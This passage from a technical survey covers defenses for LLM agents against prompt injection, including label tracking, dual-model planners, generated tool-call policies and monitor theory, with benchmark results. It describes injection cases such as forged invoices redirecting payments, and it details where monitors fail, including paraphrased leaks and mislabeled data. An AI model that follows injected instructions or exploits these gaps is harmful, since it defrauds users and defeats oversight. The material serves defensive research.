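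Permitted flow alone limits what an attacker can learn but lets him steer any action that discloses nothing. Trusted action alone would let an agent send secrets to an outsider, but only if no untrusted text had influenced the agent, in which case the user presumably wanted them sent. Costa and colleagues considered this acceptable for some tools. In their tests, an agent could send an email if the recipients were entitled to the content or the context was trusted.

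### Why simple tracking blocks too much

The trusted-action policy would also stop the genuine payment. The assistant has to open the mailbox to find the amount due, which makes its context untrusted for the rest of the loop. The policy therefore blocks even a payment to the supplier's saved account. Researchers call this accumulation of restrictions label creep.

These restrictions greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues ran a basic agent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo without any attacks. Adding tracking and policy checks reduced the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

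Changing a system's layout can reduce the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured label creep in simulated agent systems of different sizes, structures and allocations of tools. Some structural features had rank correlations of up to 0.96 with the loss of utility. But no layout could prevent the loss entirely, and the paper concludes that agents also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

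Another approach is to hide part of the input from the model. In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener picks out the passages that matter for the agent's next step. The harness joins the labels of those passages and blanks out any passage whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then proposes a call, and the user must confirm the call if it violates the policy. Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model, and the other is a small network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

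A trained screener makes mistakes, but its mistakes should not let untrusted text influence a call unnoticed. If the screener selects the attacker's email, the context becomes untrusted and the user gets a question. If it leaves the email out, the model doesn't see it. Its mistakes therefore cause needless questions or missing information.

On AgentDojo's 629 attacked instances, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Utility under attack fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. Zhong and colleagues skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user to confirm them, and the losses would have been smaller if a user had approved the legitimate ones. Utility was unusually low on Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%, because many of them tell the agent to read a web page and act on the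 content. Screening also roughly doubled running time and cost. With the language-model screener, an average banking task took 9.7 seconds instead of 4.4 and cost 3.2 cents instead of 1.5.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An agent can avoid most label creep if the model that chooses its actions never reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), a software developer, reviews *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that collects six designs of this kind. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Willison suggests assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's context fully controls what the model does next.

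The most restrictive design lets a model trigger actions but never shows it the results. An assistant built this way could open the bank's payment page for the user but could not read an invoice. In a more permissive design, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a named colleague, a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the text of the message but cannot change the recipient.

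A third design gives each untrusted document to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that looks for this month's invoices and forwards them to the accounting department. Instructions in a malicious file can get that file forwarded, but they can't make the agent send the other files elsewhere. A fourth design addresses attacks by the user, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query and deletes the message before it writes a reply.

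Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The system stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can pass that name to a tool, or have the system show the content to the user, without reading it. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, extends this pattern by having the privileged model write a short program whose data flows the system can track.

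### How FIDES pays the invoice

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to the dual-model pattern. It hides a tool result from the planner only if showing it would make the label of the planner's context more restrictive.

1. The context starts out trusted, and the planner calls the tool that reads email.
2. The tool returns emails with a label on each field. The harness moves the untrusted fields, such as the subject and body, into memory and puts variable names in their place. The planner still sees the trusted fields, and its context stays trusted.
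3. The planner needs the amount, so it sends the variable for the email's body to an isolated model and asks for the total as a number.
4. The harness stores the answer in a new variable, which is untrusted because the email is.
5. The planner proposes `send_money` with the saved account and the new variable. The harness fills in the value and checks the labels.

The call and the recipient are trusted, but the amount is not, so the strict trusted-action policy would block the payment. FIDES also supports finer policies, such as one that requires a trusted recipient for a message but accepts text from a web search. An equivalent rule for payments would allow this payment. The attacker could then falsify only the amount, and a ceiling like ScopeGate's would limit the damage.

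Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains, for example whether an invoice has arrived. The planner can read the variable, but this adds the variable's label to the context and returns the agent to simple tracking. In FIDES, the planner can instead send the isolated model a question with a fixed answer type, such as yes or no. Restricted decoding, which limits the tokens a model can produce, guarantees an answer of that type.

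The type becomes part of the label. Types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then let a payment depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer while still rejecting untrusted free text. An attacker might cause the isolated model to falsely report that no invoice has arrived, but a single bit cannot encode an account number or an instruction.

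Deciding how much untrusted text is safe to let through takes judgment. For coding agents that read untrusted documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest strict formats, such as method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this limit is short enough, because a method name within it can still read like an order to delete files.

### Tasks that depend on what the data says

What an agent can do under these restrictions depends on the task. A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data turns out to contain. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

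⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-independent if the same calls work whatever the data contains, and data-dependent otherwise. "Summarize my last three emails and send the summary to a colleague" is data-independent, because the same calls work for any emails. The agent needs an isolated model to write the summary, but the planner doesn't have to read it. "If one of the emails asks for a meeting, create the event" and "pay any bills that have arrived" are both data-dependent, but paying a known supplier's invoice to its saved account is data-independent.

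Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's user tasks by hand. They found that 5% of Workspace tasks and 10% of Travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with 43.8% in Banking and 42.9% in Slack. Simple tracking reduced utility most in Banking and Slack.

### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take one particular sequence of tool calls and let g be its overall effect on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states that differ only in their secrets, so that they look the same to an outsider who sees only public data. Explicit secrecy requires the results to look the same to that outsider too:

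d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

Here =ₗ means "equal in all public values". A given sequence of calls therefore can't copy a secret into a public place. The tracking can also enforce safety properties, which are rules that a monitor can check against the run so far, such as "no payment from an untrusted context".

The guarantee doesn't cover what someone can learn from the sequence of calls. If an assistant reads a confidential balance and makes a payment only when the balance is above 10,000 euros, anyone who sees the payment learns something about the balance. Information can also leak through the timing of calls or the length of network messages.

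A stronger property, called noninterference, also covers the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing it would amount to forbidding any call that may write public data after any call that may read secrets. An assistant that had looked at the bank balance could then do very little else, so they accept the weaker guarantee, as web browsers do.

The proof treats the model as deterministic, and the threat model assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels.

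### The results from 2025

In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic agent without policy checks. With suitable policies, none succeeded against either FIDES or simple tracking. Without the checks, 21 still succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a hidden email and following its instructions.

The systems differed in how many tasks they could still complete. The table shows utility without attacks, averaged over five runs.

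| Environment | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, simple tracking | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no checks | o1, simple tracking | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

On average over the four environments, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than simple tracking's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, a reasoning model. The rate for FIDES with o1 was still about 23 points lower than that of an agent with no checks.

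Some of that loss came from the models, which are now old. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level of its context. In Travel, it did worse with FIDES than with simple tracking, because the policies already allowed many travel tools in untrusted contexts, so the variables made the tasks harder without helping. A stronger model should make fewer such mistakes, as o1 did.

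A stronger model would still be unable to complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an injection works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tries to reduce the number of tasks lost by showing the planner the labels and policies so that it can take them into account. *APPA* (2026) finds permitted ways to continue after an action is blocked.

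The result of zero successful attacks needs some qualification. AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. Their policy for payments also checked only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. Suppose the user has not named an account, and the planner passes the account number from the attacker's email to `send_money` as a variable. The policy would allow the fraud because the planner made the call from a trusted context. The attack in the tests embedded instructions to make extra tool calls rather than falsifying a value in an expected call. A policy that also required a trusted recipient would stop the fraud, but it would block first-time payments to genuine suppliers, as AGENTCAP does.

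The tests also left out typed answers. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES without restricted decoding because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

### Who supplies the labels

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but the labels rely on knowing where the attacks will be, which a company deploying an assistant doesn't know.

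Existing metadata can supply some labels. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and the address lines show who received a message, although someone may have forwarded it since. But labeling mistakes are easy to make. In one Workspace case from the RTBAS tests, text that the user had supposedly written contained a possible injection. RTBAS did not track the text because it carried a trusted label.

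Tools can also strip labels from data. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool for sending messages, which may handle private data, and another for reading sent messages, which labels its results public. If the agent sends a secret to its own user and then reads the message back, the secret is now labeled public.

Web pages are harder still because, as Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES*, a shop's website may serve product details, customer reviews and the user's saved card from one address, and only the shop knows which is which. They adapted the FIDES approach to agents that use a browser. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators mark individual page elements as untrusted or private. SPIDES treats all other sites as untrusted. It also treats every click and form submission aimed at a trusted site as consequential, because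 a click might follow a link or delete an account.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they built and labelled themselves, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed an attacker who could dictate a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content. No attack succeeded with any of the five models, and the agents completed 67.1–86.1% of the ordinary tasks. One rival defense let through 53.2–73.2% of attacks, and another let through 4.6–6.8%.

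These results assume that pages are marked correctly. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any unmarked element as trusted and public, which saves operators work but is the opposite of denial by default. If a shop forgets to mark its review section, SPIDES treats every review as the shop's own text.

### Attacks on the text of an answer

FIDES protects the agent's actions but not its replies to the user. Costa and colleagues treat those replies as harmless, so they don't count an injection that only makes the agent praise a travel destination. An injection can also fool the isolated model, as when an email tells it to return an empty summary.

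Labels do help a little here. The harness tracks which summaries came from untrusted text, so the interface can mark or withhold them. If the assistant reports that the supplier has changed banks, a visible mark might prompt the user to phone the supplier. Without one, the user might save the attacker's account as the supplier's, and the system would then treat it as a trusted recipient for the next payment.

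### PACE

FIDES relies on tool descriptions being trustworthy, but agents increasingly use tools and instruction files from third parties. PACE, a system from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), also covers attacks through these tools and files. It makes its decision in four phases, immediately before a tool runs.

First, it freezes the proposed call and compares each argument with values it has seen before. It uses the matches to build a graph of which data went into which call. It also expands the call into its concrete effects, such as a transfer to a particular account.

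In the second phase, PACE makes two checks. A path check looks for a route through the graph from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. If there is one, PACE picks the smallest intervention that breaks it, usually blocking the call. An effect check compares each effect with permissions that fixed code derives from the user's request, including limits on arguments, budget and time. In the third phase PACE blocks, changes or allows the call, and in the fourth it records the outcome for later decisions.

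Both checks would stop the payment to the attacker's account. The path check would also stop the genuine payment if the amount came from an email, whereas the effect check would allow that payment if the user's request covered it. Li and colleagues tested different combinations of the checks on the same 1,167 cases with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Besides AgentDojo, the table includes PASB, which tests attacks on a personal assistant and its memory, and AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

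| Checks in use | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | PASB attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 66.7% |
| Path check | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 0% |
| Effect check | 0% | 64.6% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped the attacks on AgentDojo mostly by keeping the agent from acting. The effect check gave at least as much protection on these two benchmarks and kept far more utility. It also uses the recorded origin of an argument where needed. These results, from a single run of one model, suggest that origin works better as evidence about whether the user authorized an action than as a reason to block it outright.

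The complete PACE system has a third component, which adapts how calls are handled when they are executed and mainly prevents needless refusals. Complete PACE lowered utility by at most 2.92 points on eight full benchmarks with three models, but halved it on the AgentDyn cases in the table. On AgentDojo, the most effective attack never succeeded against Qwen, but succeeded 5.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.1% against GPT-5.6-luna. Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on 30 cases whose goals lay outside the user's request. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defense and in none with PACE, though with so few cases the true rate with PACE could be as high as 11.4%.

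They reran FIDES on other benchmarks and got much worse results than Costa and colleagues had. On WASP, a set of web tasks, the most effective attack succeeded in 23.8% to 40.5% of cases, depending on the model, and utility ranged from 0% to 59.5%. These are a competitor's adaptations of FIDES, and WASP provides no labels for page elements, but the results do show that the zero from 2025 doesn't automatically carry over to a new setting.

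PACE's proof is similarly limited. It covers only a version in which the path check's decision is final, but Li and colleagues tested a version that can restore a blocked call if the effect check accepts it. If blocked calls had not been restored, utility would have been much closer to the path check's 13.6%.

The graph also misses some flows. PACE detects a secret that the model has copied or put into a standard encoding, but not one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into short pieces. Simple tracking catches these flows because it assumes that everything in the context influenced the output, but this assumption also makes it block many legitimate calls.

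## Writing the rules, and what a monitor can enforce

Permission tokens and data labels restrict an agent only as well as the rules that use them, and the policies written for AGENTCAP and FIDES both had gaps. Good rules are hard to write because users ask for things the author did not foresee. Several recent systems therefore have a language model write the rules, which may let an attacker influence them. Some requirements are also impossible for any monitor to enforce by watching an agent's actions, however good the policy is.

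### A rule for the invoice

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a small rule language for tool calls. A policy is a list of rules, and each rule allows or forbids one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's saved account no more than 900 euros. A rule in Progent's style would look like this:

```
allow send_money when {
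    recipient == "SUPPLIER-SAVED-ACCOUNT"
    and 0 < amount and amount <= 900
}
```

Conditions can also test whether a value is on a list or whether text matches a pattern. An operator could use a pattern to permit email to any address at the company's domain.

When the model proposes a call, Progent gathers the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold, and if there is none, it blocks the call. A transfer to the attacker's account fails the condition on the recipient, so Progent blocks it. Progent also blocks a payment of NaN, the value that got past an early version of ScopeGate, because NaN can't satisfy the conditions on the amount.

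After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user what to do, or send the model an error message. Shi and colleagues used the error message in their tests. It gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's request so that the agent can continue the task.

An organization can add generic rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first and uses the task's own rules only for calls that the generic rules neither allow nor forbid. The organization can therefore ban large transfers regardless of a task's own rules. However, a broad generic permission is risky, because a task's own rules cannot narrow it.

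### Rules written from the user's request

Someone has to supply the account number and the limit, but a human operator who writes one policy for all tasks doesn't know them in advance. Shi and colleagues write that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, while one made for a single task is too narrow for the others. AGENTCAP instead takes the values from the task's trusted sources.

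Alternatively, a model can read the user's request and write a policy for that task alone. If the request is trustworthy, the model has seen no text from an attacker when it writes the policy. Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The initial rules, left unchanged throughout the task, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

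The weakness of this method is that requests often leave out the details. "Pay the supplier's invoice" contains no amount, so the model has to leave the amount open or guess a limit. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the values that the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls. They ran Progent and AGENTCAP on the same tasks with GPT-4o:

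| System | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 68.04% | 59.64% |
| AGENTCAP | 78.35% | 74.88% |

The difference without attacks is ten of the 97 tasks. Attack success was about the same for both systems, so Progent's stricter rules gave it no added protection. The comparison favors AGENTCAP in one respect, because its authors had the full list of user tasks when they wrote their policies, whereas Progent's model worked from one request at a time. This run used the complete version of Progent, which can revise its rules, so revision did not make up for the bad guesses.

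A rule can avoid guessing by naming the source of a value instead of the value. In Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, a model turns the user's request into permissions before the agent starts work. Each argument gets one of three restrictions:

- an exact value from the request or from a trusted record
- any value from a specified field in the output of a specified tool
- no restriction, for arguments that carry no authority

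For the invoice, a rule could fix the recipient to the saved account and tie the amount to the invoice's total. A payment to an account number from another email would then break the rule. But if the user asks the assistant to pay whatever account is on the invoice, a forged invoice would satisfy the rule, as it could in AGENTCAP.

ToolFence also keeps third-party tool descriptions from reaching the model that writes the rules. That model receives only a reviewed list of tools and their arguments, whereas the agent receives the descriptions when it searches for tools.

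### Rules revised during the task

Progent's full version lets a model change the rules as the agent learns more. After a tool call, the model first judges whether a call of that kind could justify a change. It hasn't yet seen the tool's result, so text in the result can't influence this judgment. If it could justify a change, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.

Progent then compares the draft with the current policy using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The draft P′ is a narrowing if it allows nothing new:

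A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that P′ would allow and P would not. If there are none, Progent applies the draft automatically. If the draft allows even one new call, it is an expansion and requires approval, even if it also removes many other permissions. For example, lowering the payment limit from 900 to 640 euros after reading the invoice is a narrowing, while adding the account number from the attacker's email is an expansion.

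Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. This guarantee is relative to the previous policy, so if the initial policy let the assistant pay anyone, later policies may also be too broad. An attacker who influences the model can't add a permission without approval, but might get the model to remove one that the user needs.

Progent's headline result on AgentDojo, a fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, is weak evidence about the solver. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the low rate reflects the quality of the rules that GPT-4o wrote. Automatic approval also gave better utility and security than leaving the initial rules unchanged. Rejecting all expansions reduced attack success slightly further, and a simulated reviewer who removed unsuitable rules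 reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a human would have had few to review.

When a call has no matching permission, ToolFence instead lets a separate reviewing model grant one for that exact task, tool and set of arguments. The agent must then propose the call again, and fixed code checks it. Li and colleagues used ASB (Agent Security Bench) to measure what each part contributes, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. The attacks came through tool results and the agent's stored memory.

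| Version | Utility under attack | Attack success | Model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 |
| Model reviews every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 |
| Complete ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 |
| ToolFence without new grants | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 |

Without new grants, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defense, while attack success barely improved. The rules written from the request had left out steps the tasks needed. Checking arguments mattered most for security, since attack success rose almost fivefold without it. ToolFence did slightly better than a model that judged every call, with about a third as many reviews.

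### Attacks aimed at the rule writer

A model that revises rules after reading tool results is an obvious target for attackers. Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack designed to exploit this, again approving every expansion automatically. Attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the exercise independently. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer, and ran each condition three times. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that took Progent's rule updates into account did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

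These averages include the Workspace environment, where no attack succeeded even without a defense. In Banking and Slack alone, the attack success rates are about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% with it under the adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues also suspect that tailoring the attack to the rule writer made the agent less likely to obey the attack, so the low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack. They did not test attacks optimized with access to the model's internals, or attacks confined to actions the policy already allowed.

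In this setting, Progent reduced average utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model probably writes worse rules than GPT-4o, which would explain some of the lost utility.

ToolFence was less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over long tasks, than on AgentDojo, where no attack succeeded with any of the four models that Li and colleagues tried. On AgentLAB, attack success fell from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max as the agent, and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues attribute some of the AgentLAB failures to the reviewing model, which granted overly broad permissions because a harmful action appeared necessary for the task. Rule revision thus resisted attack in the tests aimed at Progent but became a weakness over longer tasks, where the reviewer has more misleading material to judge.

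### Whether a model should write rules at all

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a ScopeGate policy come from a model's output, because an attacker's text may have influenced it. This requirement would rule out all of these systems. Narisetty and colleagues connect this concern to Anderson's 1972 requirements for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access in a secure system. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it should be small enough to verify. Progent's checking code is small, but anyone who wants to verify what it will permit must also consider what a language model might write.

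People who know the tools well write better rules than those generated automatically. On ASB, Progent's generated rules reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand, knowing which tools to trust, reduced attack success to zero. The usual objection is that hand-written rules don't scale. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write them for every step of every possible task, and the number of tools keeps growing, so someone must revise the policy for each new one.

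The objection is strongest against a model that reads untrusted text and can add permissions without review. It is much weaker against a model that reads only the user's request, because an attacker normally can't reach that model. The exception is when the request contains the attacker's text, for example because the user pasted in an email. In one ToolFence test, the only unauthorized actions that got through came from a task whose request said the attacker's account belonged to the user's "new landlord". Hand-written rules that trust the user's request would fail in the same way.

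Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, note that rule-writing systems are hard to compare because they share no formal definitions. They propose separate tests for completeness, which means the system behaves as intended when nobody attacks it, and security, which means it withstands an attacker with specified powers. Generated rules have so far had more trouble with completeness than with security, especially on tasks where the agent must find its instructions or targets as it works.

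### Rules drafted in advance and then frozen

A model can also draft rules before deployment, when there is time to check them. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the tool descriptions, records of normal tasks and examples of attacks that succeeded. The model drafts rules, a solver tests them, and the model revises them over several rounds. Administrators review the resulting policy, which then stays fixed while agents are running.

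Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to take its targets from what it reads. The table shows utility without attacks.

| Agent model | No defense | Progent | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 20.0% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 21.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 3.3% | 43.3% |

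Attack success was 3.6–11.1% without a defense, 1.1–2.9% with Progent and 0.4–0.7% with ActGov. Progent lost much less utility on AgentDojo, where it kept more than ActGov with DeepSeek-v4-pro (81.6% against 75.5%) but less with the other three models.

ActGov had an advantage because its rule writer refined the policy on half of each benchmark's combinations of task and attack before the test on the other half. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules from one benchmark to the other, no attacks succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks and 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks because the rules blocked most unfamiliar work. A company that adds new tools would have to repeat the drafting and review, so ActGov reduces the labor of writing rules by hand but doesn't remove it.

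The choice of model to write the rules also matters. In a shorter, fully automatic process with less training material, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks under rules written by DeepSeek-v4-pro, compared with 31.7% and 28.3% under rules written by two other models. Attack success stayed below 1% in all three cases, so measuring only security would not have revealed the difference.

ActGov still uses a model at runtime after its policy is frozen. The rules apply to a fixed set of facts about each call. When a fact requires judgment, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, a model supplies it by choosing from a short list of permitted answers. If the model chooses the wrong answer, the rules will produce the wrong verdict even though they are applied correctly.

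### Rules about sequences of actions

The rules so far concern one call at a time, but some actions are harmful only after others. An assistant may be allowed to read the user's bank statements and to email a supplier, but it should not email the statements to the supplier. AGENTCAP covers some of these cases by requiring certain permissions before others and forbidding certain combinations.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, write rules of this kind in answer set programming, a language in which an author states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows. A rule for the bank statements might look like this, where `:-` means "if":

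```
deny(send_email) :- already_read(bank_statements),
                    outside_company(recipient).
```

The ToolGuardian evaluation used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with a sequence of actions. In one sequence, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is harmless alone, but together they could send private records to an outside service. The full set of rules classified all 20 scenarios correctly, as did a version written in ordinary program code and a language model given the same policy in writing.

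When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary-code version, it still judged every individual action correctly but missed four of the eight sequences. Without its explicit rules, the language model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right, wrongly blocking four and wrongly allowing one. The perfect scores don't predict performance in deployment, since the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. The failures are more informative because they show that an agent can do something forbidden even when every check on its individual calls works.

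ToolFence tracks a task's progress with a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold markers and transitions that move the markers between places. One set of places records the current stage, another the permissions, and a third the data that tools have returned. Data can supply a value that a permission requires, but it can't create a permission.

For the invoice, the stages might be "request received", "invoice read" and "supplier paid". A payment can go ahead only if four conditions hold:

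1. The task is at the "invoice read" stage.
2. The tool and the type of effect match a permission.
3. The recipient and the amount satisfy their restrictions.
4. The permission has at least one use left.

ToolFence reserves the use before making the payment. If the payment succeeds, the use is gone and the task moves to "supplier paid", so an identical second payment fails. If the payment definitely did not happen, the use becomes available again. If the bank's reply never arrives, the use stays reserved until someone establishes whether the payment went through, because an agent that tried again might otherwise pay twice.

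Li and colleagues measured the effect of adding these conditions one at a time. They used 551 proposed actions, some from agents under attack and some they constructed. Of the 551, 285 were unauthorized. The table gives the share of those 285 that got through.

| Conditions checked | AgentDojo Banking | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Tool and source of arguments | 84.5% | 79.6% |
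| Tool, source and stage | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

All the legitimate proposals passed at every level. The two large drops are partly due to Li and colleagues deliberately adding actions at the wrong stage and repeated uses of spent permissions to the test. The stage condition and the limit on uses each stopped 113 proposals. Real attackers might try such proposals less often, but the results confirm that checking only the tool and the source of its arguments won't catch them.

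### Schneider's limit

A monitor that remembers earlier actions can enforce many more rules than one that checks each call in isolation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes precisely which policies such a monitor can enforce by watching a program's actions and halting the program before an action that would break the policy.

As Basin (2012) summarizes the result, monitoring of this kind can enforce a policy only if it is a safety property. "Safety" has a technical meaning here. A run is the sequence of actions from the start of a program onward, and a policy is a safety property if every forbidden run breaks it at some definite step, after which nothing can put matters right. Write P for the set of acceptable runs, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ,

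σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, σ[..i] followed by any continuation is also ∉ P

"Never pay an account that the user has not approved" is a safety property because the violation occurs at the moment of payment and no later action can undo it. A monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the run just before the payment. "Don't email outsiders after reading the bank statements" is also a safety property, but the monitor has to record whether the agent has read the statements.

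Schneider introduced security automata to express exactly this class of policies. For the bank statements, an automaton needs two states:

```
STATEMENTS NOT READ
    read statements   -> move to STATEMENTS READ
    any other action  -> stay here

STATEMENTS READ
    email an outsider -> no transition, so halt
    any other action  -> stay here
```

"The supplier must eventually be paid" is not a safety property. However long the agent delays, it could still pay at the next step, so it never definitely violates the rule at any particular moment. Halting the agent would only ensure that the supplier was never paid.

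Adding a deadline, such as requiring that the supplier be paid by Friday, gives the violation a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop the deadline from passing. Later refinements of Schneider's theory therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. A monitor also can't prevent actions that an agent takes outside the monitored interface.

Some monitors can suppress an action or insert one of their own, as well as halt the program. Researchers model them as edit automata. They can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by an entry in the accounts. A monitor that can only halt the agent has no definite step at which to act, but an edit automaton can add the entry itself immediately after the payment. Progent does a simple form of editing when it replaces a forbidden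 call with an error message and lets the agent continue. Inserting actions is harder, because the monitor needs the authority to perform them and enough information to get them right. To pay a supplier on the agent's behalf, for example, it would need the correct account and amount.

### Why secrecy depends on more than one run

This kind of analysis cannot check some policies, because no single run contains enough information to show whether the agent obeyed them. Secrecy is the most important example.

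Suppose an assistant looks up the user's bank balance, finds 12,000 euros and emails the supplier, "We are ready to pay." Whether the email reveals anything about the balance depends on what the assistant would have done if the balance had been different. If it always sends that email, the supplier learns nothing about the balance. If it sends the email only when the balance is above 10,000 euros, the supplier learns that the account holds more than that. The recorded actions are identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only those actions can't distinguish the two cases.

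Secrecy is therefore a condition on a set of possible runs, and checking it requires comparing them. Inserting or suppressing actions doesn't show a monitor what the agent would have done with a different balance. This is why FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker.

A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as a ban on all outside email once the agent has seen the balance. Such a ban also blocks harmless emails.

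### Checking a policy before deployment

Fixed rules can still be wrong. As Ravindran and Deochake say of their own system, "determinism is not the same as correctness." But formal rules have an exact meaning, so software can check them for some mistakes before any agent runs.

ActGov's solver does this while the rules are still in draft. The policy's authors first state properties that must always hold, for example that no action may send data out of the company on the instructions of untrusted content. Let r be a combination of facts about a call, v the policy's verdict on it, and A the required property. The solver searches for a case in which

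r is possible, the policy gives verdict v for r, and A(r, v) is false

If it finds one, the model receives the case as a counterexample and revises the rules. If there is none, the policy satisfies that property for every combination of facts it can represent. The result doesn't cover properties that nobody thought to state, or calls whose facts the model gets wrong.

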